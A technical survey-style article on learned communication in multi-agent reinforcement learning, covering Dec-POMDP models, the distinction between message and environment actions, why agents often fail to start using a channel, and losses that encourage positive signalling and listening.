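# Learned communication channels in multi-agent reinforcement learning: how they fail, and why messages are separated from environment actions

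## Background: agents that learn to act and to send messages

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent often observes only part of that environment, so it can help if agents tell each other what they have observed. Some researchers therefore give the agents a message channel without specifying what any message means. The agents have to learn how to use it during training, while they are also learning how to act.

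Deep-learning research on learned communication began with two papers from the same month. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2016) and Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, 2016) trained neural networks that developed their own codes for communicating.

A toy problem shows what such a channel is for. Two agents, a sender and a receiver, are in separate rooms. In each round, either the left or the right exit is open, at random, and only the sender can see which. The sender can transmit one symbol, 0 or 1, and the receiver must choose an exit. Both agents score 1 if the receiver picks the open exit and 0 otherwise.

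### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent repeats a loop: it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that takes what it has observed so far and gives an action, or a probability for each action. Training searches for a policy with a high return. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less:

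G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Since nobody shows the agent the right action, it must sometimes try actions that currently look worse, which is called exploration. A common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Foerster and colleagues set ε to 0.05.

Most algorithms belong to one of two families, and Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact account of both. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(h, a) of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a after history h (its past actions and observations) and then acts as well as it can. After every step it corrects the estimate:

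Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the history one step later, the maximum is taken over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one. Deep versions replace the table of estimates with a neural network.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, plays out an episode and then changes the policy's parameters ψ for each action taken:

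ψ ← ψ + α γᵗ G ∇ log π(a | h)

with G now counting rewards from step t onwards. Actions that came before a high return become more likely, and the higher the return, the harder the push.

### Several agents, each with a partial view

The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, and the two-exit problem fits it like this:

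| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-exit problem |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | sender and receiver |
| S | the states of the world, with a starting distribution b₀ | left open or right open, each with probability ½ |
| Aᵢ | the actions of agent i; a joint action **a** has one for each agent | sender: transmit 0 or 1 at step 1; receiver: wait at step 1, go left or right at step 2 |
| T(s, **a**, s′) | the probability that **a** turns state s into s′ | the open exit stays the same all episode |
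| R(s, **a**) | one reward for the whole team | 1 if the receiver takes the open exit, otherwise 0 |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | sender: which exit is open; receiver: nothing, 0 or 1 |
| O(**a**, s′, **o**) | the probability of joint observation **o** after **a** leads to s′ | the receiver observes the symbol that the sender has just transmitted |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 2 |
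| γ | the discount factor | 1 |

Each agent has a local policy πᵢ, which depends on its own history hᵢ and on nothing else. The joint policy is the product of the local ones:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × …

This product makes the joint policy decentralised. The receiver's factor is not conditioned on the sender's observations, so they can influence the receiver's choice only through a symbol. J(π) denotes the expected return of a joint policy π.

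One episode, with a team that has already learned, might run as follows.

| Step | Sender observes | Message | Receiver observes | Receiver's move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left exit open | 1 | nothing | wait | 0 |
| 2 | left exit open | none | 1 | left | 1 |

The return is 1. The symbol 1 means "left" only by convention, and a team that used 0 for left would do equally well. A protocol is the shared rule by which senders choose messages and receivers respond to them, and this problem is small enough to list every deterministic one. The sender can assign symbols to exits in four ways and the receiver can assign exits to symbols in four ways, which makes sixteen joint policies. Two of them always find the open exit, and two always miss it because the receiver takes each symbol to mean the opposite exit. In the remaining twelve, either the sender transmits the same symbol whatever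 it sees or the receiver goes the same way whatever it receives, so the expected return is ½, the same as for guessing.

Listing every joint policy is impractical for all but the smallest problems. Finding the best joint policy of a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. For a single agent that observes the full state, the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Researchers therefore settle for learning a good joint policy from samples.

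The setting is cooperative because the agents share a single reward R. For agents with separate rewards, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) distinguishes adversarial settings, where goals are opposed, from mixed settings, where goals partly overlap.

### Training a team

The simplest way to train a team is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats its partners as part of the environment. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019) credits Ming Tan with formalising this approach for Q-learning in 1993. Each agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem if its partners' policies stayed fixed, but those policies change as the partners learn.

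Suppose that, partway through training, the sender transmits 0 in 80% of the rounds when the left exit is open and in 20% of the rounds when the right one is. For the receiver, going left after a 0 is then worth 0.8, and its Q-value drifts towards that number. If the sender then learns the opposite habit, going left after a 0 is worth 0.2, although nothing about the exits has changed. This problem is called non-stationarity, because each agent's environment changes as its partners learn. It makes old experience misleading, so Foerster and colleagues switched off experience replay, the usual practice of training on stored past episodes. According to Amato, it is still an open question whether independent Q-learning converges, and to what. Policy-gradient learners, by contrast, reach at least a local optimum under mild assumptions.

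A more common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which typically happens in a simulator, the algorithm may use any available information, including every agent's observations, the true state and the partners' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history, including any messages it has received. A simple version is parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one network. The copies can still behave differently because they receive different observations and usually the agent's index as an input.

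Central information doesn't always help. In one popular family of methods, a central value estimate guides each agent's policy. Amato notes that these methods are equivalent in theory to their independent counterparts under mild assumptions, and that in practice they often perform about as well and sometimes worse.

### Why let agents invent the code?

Before 2016, engineers mostly wrote the communication protocol themselves. Sukhbaatar and colleagues give the example of robot soccer, where designers had the robots report their position and their proximity to the ball at every step. Amato cites a 2002 result by Pynadath and Tambe that if communication is instant, noiseless and carries no penalty, the best protocol is for agents to send each other all their observations at every step.

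Sending the full observation is usually intractable. A shorter message might work as well, but the designer does not know in advance which information the task requires. Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad give this as the reason for learning the messages.

A lever game from Sukhbaatar and colleagues illustrates how much a learned channel can help. Each round draws five agents from a pool of 500. Each agent knows only its own number, and all five must pull different levers. With a learned channel and training by reward alone, the agents pulled 94% of the maximum number of distinct levers, compared with 59% without a channel. The 59% baseline is weak, since pulling levers at random would average about 67%, but 94% is still far above chance.

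In *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize this whole line of work for producing codes that fit one task and that people struggle to read. The agents in this report start from symbols with no meaning, unlike agents built on large language models, which start from natural language.

Messages can be discrete or continuous. A discrete message is one symbol from a finite list, and an agent can pick it the same way it picks a move. A continuous message is a vector of real numbers passed from one network to another. A slight change in the sender's parameters slightly changes a continuous message, and therefore what the receiver does, so backpropagation (the procedure that computes how each parameter contributed to an error) can run from the receiver back into the sender. Backpropagation cannot run through a hard choice between symbols, such as 0 and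 1, so the sender then has to learn from reward.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared discrete symbols with continuous vectors at a simulated road junction, where cars that could see only a very short distance had to avoid collisions. Their simplest network failed in 20.6% of runs without communication, 15.8% with discrete symbols and 2.2% with continuous vectors. The first two figures varied so much between repetitions (by 14.1 and 9.3 points) that the discrete symbols may have contributed nothing. On an easier junction, they clearly helped, reducing failures from 15.8% to 1.1%. Continuous vectors are not always an option, though, because real communication networks typically carry discrete messages in limited amounts, as Chen and colleagues point out.

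### Self-play and cross-play

Researchers usually score agents together with the partners they trained with, which is self-play. Cross-play pairs agents from different training runs. For two separately trained teams π₁ and π₂ of two agents each, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, define the cross-play score as

XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ J(π₁¹, π₂²) + J(π₂¹, π₁²) ]

where the superscript marks the agent's role. The formula seats the first team's sender with the second team's receiver, then the other way round, and averages.

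If one team learns to use 0 for left and another learns to use 0 for right, each has a perfect self-play score of 1, but their cross-play score is 0. If training produces either code equally often, the average cross-play score over many pairs of teams is ½, so with an unfamiliar partner the channel is no better on average than guessing. Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used cross-play as a low-effort proxy for whether a training method might produce agents that can coordinate with people.

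### One kind of action or two?

The Dec-POMDP table above treats the sender's symbols as ordinary actions. Goldman and Zilberstein's 2004 variant, the Dec-POMDP-Com, lists messages separately and gives them costs. Amato observes that the plain model can represent the same thing if one adds the messages to the actions and observations and the costs to the reward. Separating messages from actions therefore doesn't change what can be represented, but it can make a great deal of difference to agents that must learn their policies by trial and error.

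Suppose the sender can also turn a crank that earns the team a small reward at each step. Turning the crank is an environment action, since it changes the world or the rewards, while transmitting a symbol is a message action, whose only direct effect is on what the receiver observes. If the sender must choose between them, it gives up the crank's reward whenever it sends a message, and the team gains nothing in return while the receiver ignores the symbols. If the sender makes a separate choice for each at every step, it can send messages without giving up that reward. But it then gives up no more reward by sending a meaningless symbol than an informative one, and nothing in the room determines which exit 0 refers to.

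Agents can also communicate without a channel by signaling through their moves. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, finds that this scales well but often performs worse than explicit messages, because each action then has to serve two purposes. Researchers who study these channels therefore often ask whether sending a message should be a separate kind of action from moving, and what goes wrong either way.

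## What separates a message action from an environment action

In the two-exit problem, turning the crank is an environment action and transmitting a symbol is a message action. In a Dec-POMDP, an environment action can affect the transition probabilities T(s, **a**, s′) or the reward R(s, **a**). If an agent sends a different message, or none, while everyone else's actions stay the same, T and R keep their values, and only the probabilities of what other agents observe next can change. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) similarly describes a message as an action "whose only effect is on others' inputs".

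A message action cannot change the state or the rewards, but an environment action may also change what a partner observes. A robot that drives across a room in full view of its partner changes both the state and the partner's observations. The drive is still an environment action, because any action that affects the state or the rewards counts as one, whether or not anyone learns something from it.

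### Three formal versions

Researchers have written the distinction down in several ways, which differ in what an agent may do in a single step. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, split agent i's action set into two parts with no members in common:

Aᵢ = Aᵢᵉ ∪ Aᵢᵐ,  Aᵢᵉ ∩ Aᵢᵐ = ∅

Here Aᵢᵉ is the set of environment actions and Aᵢᵐ the set of messages, which are sequences of discrete symbols that the other agents observe at the next step. Each message has a fixed cost, which Lowe and colleagues set to zero. This makes theirs a cheap-talk channel, meaning a dedicated channel for costless, non-binding messages. Read literally, the union of the two sets means that an agent picks either a move or a message at each step. But in their experiments, one agent sends a message in each round, the other replies, and then both act at the same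 time, so sending a message never replaces a move. The experiments use matrix games, in which a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions.

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019), every agent chooses an environment action and a message at every step, each from its own set. The transition and reward functions take only the environment actions as arguments, so a message cannot directly change the state or the rewards. Each agent has separate policies for environment actions (π_A) and messages (π_M). *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2020) writes the same arrangement as a Cartesian product, Aᵢ = Aᵢᵉ × Aᵢᵐ, the set of all pairs of one environment action and one message. An agent with five moves and four symbols has twenty such pairs, whereas it would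 have only nine options if it chose either a move or a symbol at each step.

Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023), in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop these versions' assumption that the channel is always available. They too divide actions into environment actions and message actions, but the message actions work only in a subset of states, S_comm. In their main example, the sender must first walk to a working phone booth. Walking there is an environment action that is useful only because it makes a message possible. If S_comm contains every state, this is the same as the usual setting, so Lo and colleagues call their version a strict generalisation of it.

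In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) point out that in the usual models of costly, delayed, noisy or intermittent communication, messages influence the agents' actions, but those actions don't affect whether the agents can communicate later. Their own model lets the chance of communicating depend on the state and on the agents' actions.

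### Situated and unsituated settings

An older classification, proposed by Wagner and colleagues in 2003, divides whole simulations into situated and unsituated. *Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) restates it. A simulation is situated if an agent has both communicative and non-communicative actions, and unsituated if the agent has only one kind. Sending and receiving a signal both count as communicative. An action that changes only the agent's own internal state counts as non-communicative.

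Kalinowska and colleagues themselves use the word more narrowly, in a division of communication into three types:

- On a cheap-talk channel, messages are free and go out at every step, so agents never have to consider whether to send one.
- Agents can communicate through environment actions that their partners observe. These actions are binding, since they change the world and the reward whatever anyone reads into them.
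- In situated communication, an agent must give up an environment action in order to communicate. It pays an opportunity cost, which arises without any penalty in the reward function.

A setting can therefore be situated in the 2003 sense while its communication is cheap talk, as variants of the two-exit problem show.

| What the sender can do | Sender's setting, by the 2003 scheme | Type of communication |
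|---|---|---|
| Transmit a symbol and nothing else | unsituated | cheap talk |
| Turn the crank and transmit a symbol in the same step | situated | cheap talk |
| Turn the crank or transmit a symbol, one per step | situated | situated communication |
| Turn the crank, which the receiver can hear, with no symbols available | unsituated | communication through environment actions |

The matrix games belong in the second row. Lowe and colleagues call them in some ways the simplest situated environment, which is correct under the 2003 scheme. Kalinowska and colleagues cite them as an example of situated communication, but that doesn't seem to fit, because the agents exchange messages before they act and lose nothing by sending them.

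### Cases near the line

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and work as a team to play the cards in order. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint, which points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as having no separate communication channel and mixing communication with environment actions. A hint takes up the turn and uses one of the team's eight initial information tokens, so it changes the state and is an environment action.

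The same hint also reveals a fact that the rules guarantee to be true, and players can attach a further meaning to it by convention. A player who learns only that one card is red may conclude that it is playable, because a teammate would otherwise have had little reason to point it out. In a formal model of the game, the spent token belongs to T and the revealed fact to O. The convention exists only in the players' policies, so a scheme that sorts actions by their effects will miss it.

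Scouting actions gather information for the agent that takes them. In *Formal models and algorithms for decentralized decision making under uncertainty*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2008) describe a problem in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure. Before opening a door, either agent can listen for an imperfect clue to where the tiger is. Much like a message, listening changes only what an agent observes, not where the tiger is. But it is an environment action, because it reduces reward and the observation goes to the agent that listens, not to its partner. The partner learns something only if it can see the other agent listening.

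Asking a question can work in a similar way. In the maze task of Kalinowska and colleagues, the listener can move in four directions or stay in place, and in the situated version it receives a hint from the speaker only after staying in place. Staying in place looks communicative under the 2003 scheme, since it is a way of receiving a signal, but it isn't a message action under the stricter definition, because its purpose is to change what the listener itself observes. It is better to treat it as an environment action that the listener takes in order to communicate. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step spent this way reduces the value of reaching the target by 1%. When hints arrive at every step anyway, staying in place only delays the listener.

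Two robots holding opposite ends of a bar are an easier case. When one pulls, the other moves, so the pull is an environment action, even though the second robot can also sense which way its partner is heading. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (first published in 2004), consider a similar case, in which two rovers push the same obstacle from different sides and each one's final position depends on the other's push. They call information that reaches an agent through its ordinary observations indirect communication, as opposed to direct communication by message. Indirect communication may need no deliberate act. For example, if a site has room for only one robot, a robot standing there can infer that its partner is somewhere else.

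Goldman and Zilberstein also give conditions that rule such leaks out. The state has to divide into two parts, one for each agent, so that both the transition probabilities and the observation probabilities factor:

P = P₁ × P₂ and O = O₁ × O₂

The probabilities of each agent's next local state and observation then depend only on its own part of the state and its own action. If the agents also have no common background feature to observe, they can learn the full state only through messages.

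The flashlight is the hardest case to classify. A rover can switch on a light, which changes what the other rover can see. If the light uses no resources and takes no time, switching it on is almost a message action, even though nobody built a channel. If it drains a battery that the rovers need for driving, switching it on is an environment action. The classification depends on what the designer includes in the state and the rewards, so using the same light can be either kind of action.

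### Four things that "separation" can mean

When researchers separate messages from environment actions, they may be separating any of four things:

1. A separate channel in the environment. The task itself passes symbols between agents without letting them affect the state or the rewards. Hanabi has no such channel.
2. Separate outputs of the policy. The agent chooses an environment action and, separately, a message. In a neural network this usually takes two output layers, and the one that chooses messages is the message head. The alternative is a single choice from one list that contains both moves and messages.
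3. Separate network parameters. The computation that produces messages has no weights in common with the computation that produces environment actions.
4. A separate training signal. Messages learn from something other than the reward that trains the environment actions, or from the same reward by a different route.

A system can have some of these kinds of separation without the others. Lowe and colleagues gave their agents a dedicated channel and two output layers, but both layers sat on top of the same two-layer network, and a single reward trained both. For comparison, they also trained agents with a separate network for messages but kept the same reward, which added the third kind of separation without the fourth.

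Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), a method from the 2016 paper by Foerster and colleagues, trains messages and environment actions with different signals but uses mostly the same parameters for both. As Lo and colleagues describe it, one network outputs both Q-values for the environment actions and real-valued messages. During training, the receiver's error passes back through the channel and directly adjusts the sender's messages. Eccles and colleagues separate the training signals differently, by adding one loss term for speakers and another for listeners.

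A separate channel doesn't imply separate outputs either. A sender that must choose between turning the crank and sending a symbol has a dedicated channel, but it makes only one choice per step. Even if its messages had their own network, it would still lose a crank turn each time it sent one. Likewise, making messages free does not separate layers that serve both outputs. A claim that separation helped or failed to help is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four the experiment changed.

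### The case for dropping the distinction

The problem can be stated without separating messages from environment actions, as Amato observed of Goldman and Zilberstein's Dec-POMDP-Com. That model extends the Dec-POMDP with a message alphabet Σ and a cost function C_Σ, and includes a zero-cost null message for an agent that transmits nothing. At each step the agents act, observe the result, and then send messages that arrive immediately. Each agent has one local policy for acting and another for communicating.

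Seuken and Zilberstein proved that this model is equivalent to the plain Dec-POMDP. One direction is immediate, since a Dec-POMDP is a Dec-POMDP-Com with an empty alphabet. For the other direction, they fold the messages into the ordinary actions and observations:

- Every state s becomes two states, ⟨s, 0⟩ for acting and ⟨s, 1⟩ for sending messages, and the horizon doubles from H to 2H.
- Each agent's action set becomes Aᵢ ∪ Σ.
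- An environment action leads from ⟨s, 0⟩ to ⟨s′, 1⟩ with the original probability T(s, **a**, s′). A message leads from ⟨s, 1⟩ back to ⟨s, 0⟩ with certainty, and the team pays its cost.
- For every combination of messages there is a new observation, which the agents receive with certainty after sending that combination.
- An action of the wrong kind, such as a message in an acting state, earns a reward of minus infinity.

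For any threshold K, the new problem has a joint policy worth more than K exactly when the original does. The doubling is necessary because agents in a Dec-POMDP-Com choose their messages after seeing what their latest action did. If an agent instead picks a move and a message together and the message arrives at the next step, as in the model of Eccles and colleagues, one can treat each pair as a single action.

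Seuken and Zilberstein define two models as equivalent if both are complete for the same complexity class. This definition alone establishes only a weak connection, since unrelated problems can both be NEXP-complete. Their construction establishes a stronger one, because it converts policies from one model to the other without changing their values. Researchers still build on results of this kind. For example, Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their 2026 model covers both the Dec-POMDP and the Dec-POMDP-Com.

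Choosing a message and an environment action together is still a different task from choosing them separately. In *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, an earlier version of the work, Seuken and Zilberstein (2005) stress that the action sets of a Dec-POMDP-Com contain no messages. In the translation, action steps and message steps alternate, so an agent never gives up a move to send a message.

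Adding the symbols to the action set without the extra steps produces a different problem, because the sender can no longer turn the crank and send a symbol in the same step. Suppose each turn of the crank gives a reward of c and an episode has H steps. If the sender can do both at once, the best return is Hc + 1. If it must choose, sending one informative symbol gives a return of (H − 1)c + 1, while turning the crank at every step and letting the receiver guess gives Hc + ½. Communicating then gives a higher return only if c is less than ½.

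### What equal values leave out

Seuken and Zilberstein grant that the distinction "might seem unnecessary for practical applications" but defend it as an aid to analysis. For example, Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if agents' combined observations determine the state and all messages have the same cost, no language does better than reporting observations. The result can fail if costs differ, because a robot might do just as well by sending one coordinate at a lower cost than sending two. A theorem like this is hard to state without a separate list of messages.

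The objection to dropping the distinction is stronger for agents that have to learn. Garrido-Merchán warns that a reduction that is valid for planning, where the model is known, may not be usable for learning from experience. A planner can avoid the forbidden actions, to which the translation assigns a reward of minus infinity, but an ε-greedy learner sometimes picks actions at random. It therefore has some chance of turning the crank in a message state, which makes its expected return minus infinity however good the rest of its policy is. An engineer could block the forbidden choices, but only by telling the algorithm which actions are messages.

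Even without that problem, equivalence concerns the value of the best joint policy, and training may end at a different policy. In the two-exit problem, most possible protocols are no better than guessing. Garrido-Merchán notes that adding a free channel to a game preserves every equilibrium the game already had (an equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve on by changing only its own part). In these preserved equilibria, the agents play as before, and they send messages that carry no information and ignore the ones they receive. A training run that finishes with an unused channel has therefore converged to an equilibrium of the game, even though the optimal value is still 1.

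The distinction also affects what an observer can measure. To test whether a symbol influences the receiver, a researcher can replace a 0 with a 1, keep everything else fixed and compare what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues define positive listening by a similar comparison, between the receiver's behaviour with a message and with a blank in its place. With the two robots and their bar, replacing a pull with a push also moves the second robot, so a difference in what it does next could come from its new position or from what it has inferred about its partner.

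Ahilan and Dayan use the same property in training. Stored experience becomes outdated as senders change their codes, so Ahilan and Dayan keep the stored episodes but replace each old message with one that the sender's current policy would send. The recorded states and environment rewards remain valid because the message never affected them directly. Replacing an old move is much harder, since the effects of environment actions are generally difficult to predict and the record contains only what followed the move the agent actually made.

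## Why agents often never start using a channel

A sender and receiver benefit from a channel only when the sender's messages are informative and the receiver responds to them. If neither is happening yet, an agent that changes its behavior alone gains nothing, so neither has a reason to start. Eccles and colleagues call this a joint exploration problem. It helps explain why training so often ends in the equilibrium where the channel goes unused. The two-exit problem is simple enough to work this out exactly.

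### Two gradients that vanish together

In a version without the crank, 0 stands for left and 1 for right. The sender transmits the symbol for the open exit with probability ½ + x, and the receiver takes the exit that the symbol stands for with probability ½ + y, where x and y lie between −½ and ½. An agent whose value is zero chooses at random, and one whose value is negative tends to use the opposite code.

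The receiver finds the open exit if the symbol is right and it follows the symbol, or if the symbol is wrong and it does the opposite. The expected return is therefore

J = (½ + x)(½ + y) + (½ − x)(½ − y) = ½ + 2xy

and its gradients are

∂J/∂x = 2y and ∂J/∂y = 2x

Each agent's gradient depends only on the other agent's behavior. If the receiver ignores the symbols, y is 0 and the sender can't affect the reward by changing what it sends. If the sender transmits at random, x is 0 and the receiver can't do better than guessing. When x and y are both 0, both gradients are 0 and the team stays at ½.

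Random exploration does little to help. Suppose a sender always transmits 0 and a receiver always goes left. The return stays at ½ if only one of them changes its policy. If both happen to start using the symbols at the same time, they are as likely to adopt a protocol in which the receiver always misses the open exit as one in which it always finds it.

Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, derive a similar product for a game in which a right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess loses 1. The expected reward is (p₁ − p₂)(q_X − q_Y), where the first factor is the difference between the sender's behaviour in the two states and the second is the difference between the receiver's responses to the two symbols. They also penalize the sender for talking and the receiver for listening. Early in training the product is close to zero but the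 penalties are not, so the agents can learn to stop talking and listening before they have agreed on a code. In simulations, agents that did not model each other succeeded less often as the penalties rose. If one agent's policy stays fixed, however, the other can learn the code from it.

A cheap-talk channel has no such penalties, and the point x = y = 0 is unstable there. If both agents followed their exact gradients, x + y would grow exponentially while x − y shrank, so almost any small imbalance would grow into one of the two working codes. But real learners have to estimate their gradients from noisy rewards. With y = 0.01, the right symbol leads to a reward in 51% of rounds and the wrong symbol in 49%. The sender needs about 10,000 rounds to tell those rates apart at two standard errors, and the receiver's policy will probably have drifted by then.

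### A safe option makes silence stable

Suppose the receiver has a third choice, a hatch that always gives a reward of 0.6. A receiver that follows every symbol (y = ½) gets an average reward of ½ + x, so following is better than taking the hatch only if x exceeds 0.1. If the sender's symbols match the open exit 55% of the time, they carry information, but the receiver still does best to ignore them and take the hatch.

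Suppose the receiver takes the hatch with probability s. Then

J = 0.6s + (1 − s)(½ + 2xy)

The return rises with s as long as 2xy is below 0.1, which is always true near silence. As s approaches 1, the gradients for x and y become 2(1 − s)y and 2(1 − s)x, which approach zero. A small step away from silence no longer grows, because the receiver goes back to the hatch and the team gets a return of 0.6. If x and y rise together, leaving the hatch raises the return only once the sender is right about 72% of the time and the receiver follows it equally often.

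According to Eccles and colleagues, if a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, the receiver should ignore any sender whose messages are close enough to random.

A safe option can also exist without a hatch. If the left exit is open in 60% of rounds, always going left earns an average of 0.6, and the sender's symbols are again worth following only when x exceeds 0.1. Evolutionary game theorists have found the same effect in populations that change by replicator dynamics, under which strategies with above-average payoffs spread. Skyrms writes in *Signals* that equilibria without a perfect code are dynamically unstable in the simplest case, where the states are equally likely, but he describes unequal probabilities as the "bad news". *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains why populations facing unequal probabilities frequently end up without communication.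 Agents that use a code do badly whenever they meet agents that ignore signals, and acting as if the more probable state holds earns enough to make it hard for a code to spread.

A common aid to exploration makes matters worse. Many policy-gradient algorithms include an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping choices unpredictable. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is highest when all the options are equally likely. For a sender with two symbols and a small x, it is roughly log 2 − 2x², so a bonus with weight β changes the sender's gradient to

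2(1 − s)y − 4βx

While the receiver keeps taking the hatch, the first term is close to zero and the second pulls x back towards zero. If x reaches 0.15 by chance, the receiver would do better to follow the sender's messages, but x may drop below 0.1 again before the receiver learns to do so. Removing the bonus can also fail, because the sender may then settle on one symbol before it has tried the others.

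### A receiver that adapts at once

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, prove a more optimistic result. Their sender is a Q-learner that observes a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message. The receiver then picks a number, and each agent loses the squared difference between the two numbers. The receiver knows the sender's current policy and always responds optimally.

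Under these conditions, a channel does not stay unused ("babbling", in their terms). If one Q-value rises slightly by chance, the sender uses a certain message a little more often in one state. The receiver then shifts its choice a little towards that state, which raises the reward there, so the sender uses the message even more often. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 21 states from a babbling start, and every run ended with at least 98% of the gain that perfect communication would bring.

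This result depends on a receiver that never lags behind the sender and can make small adjustments, so that even faint information is useful. In the two-exit problem without the hatch, such a receiver would jump to y = ½ as soon as x rose above zero, and the sender's gradient would jump from 0 to 1. When two agents start learning together, neither has such a partner. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that communication might collapse into babbling if the receiver adapted more slowly than the sender.

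Exploration makes messages less informative even in this model. Because the sender picks some messages at random, the receiver responds with a number closer to the middle. The sender learns to exaggerate in return and ends up using the same messages for several of the most extreme states.

### Losses that reward using the channel

Eccles and colleagues appear to have been the first to address the start-up problem directly in deep reinforcement learning. They added their two loss terms, which are quantities that training tries to reduce, to reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). In RIAL, which comes from the 2016 paper by Foerster and colleagues, agents learn their messages from reward, just as they learn their moves.

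The sender's term encourages positive signalling, which means that its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. One measure of this is the mutual information between the message m and the sender's history h:

I(m; h) = H(π̄_M) − E[H(π_M(· | h))]

Here π̄_M is the sender's message policy averaged over all histories. The mutual information is high if the sender uses all its symbols about equally often overall but chooses predictably in each situation.

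Maximising this quantity directly led to poor solutions. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the cause is the shape of the loss, and Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, spell out part of the argument. Suppose a sender transmits 0 for the left exit 90% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.33. To change its preferred symbol gradually, it has to pass through a point where 0 and 1 are equally likely and the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. A loss that heavily penalises entropy in each situation therefore tends to lock in whatever code the sender happens to find first. The loss that Eccles and colleagues used aims for a moderate entropy instead:

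L_ps = −E[ λH(π̄_M) − (H(π_M(· | h)) − H_target)² ]

The weight λ balances the two terms, and H_target is typically about half the maximum entropy. In the two-exit problem, that target means sending the preferred symbol 89% of the time. The loss would drive x to about 0.39 or −0.39, both far enough from zero to make the symbols worth more than the hatch.

The receiver's term encourages positive listening, which means that a received message changes what the receiver does:

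L_pl = −Σₐ | π_A(a | h) − π̄_A(a | h′) |

The history h′ is the receiver's history with every message removed, and π̄_A estimates how the receiver would act on average if it did not know the messages. Eccles and colleagues obtain this estimate by running the receiver's network with zeros in place of the messages and training that output to predict the policy the receiver follows when it gets them. The sum is the L1 distance between the two policies. A version that removed only the latest message brought no improvement.

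In the two-exit problem without the hatch, the L1 distance is 2|y|, so the loss pushes y away from zero in either direction. With the hatch, the weight on the loss also matters, because a receiver that leaves the hatch to follow random symbols gives up 0.1 per round. A weight below 0.1 would not be enough to make it leave.

### Results on two tasks

The first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The sender sees one digit and transmits one of 20 symbols. The receiver sees the symbol and a second digit, and has to name the sum of the two digits. Both earn a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Agents that do not communicate can average at most 0.1, and Eccles and colleagues counted a run as good if its final average reward exceeded 0.2.

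In the second task, Treasure Hunt, two agents move through a grid with treasure at the bottom of one of four vertical tunnels. One agent can check the tunnels quickly from below but can never reach the treasure. The other can reach it, but without help has to search the tunnels one at a time. Each time they collect the treasure, a new one appears. An episode lasts 500 steps, and agents send one of five symbols at each step. A run of this task counts as good if its final reward is above 13, the highest in 50 runs without communication.

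| Loss added | Good runs, MNIST sums | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Mean final reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Each row summarises 50 runs per task. Either loss clearly helps. The signalling loss did better than the listening loss on both tasks, but the 95% intervals overlap (in Treasure Hunt, 71–92% for signalling and 50–76% for listening), so it is less certain which is better. On the MNIST task, runs that passed the threshold usually came close to full reward, with average final rewards between 0.92 and 0.99.

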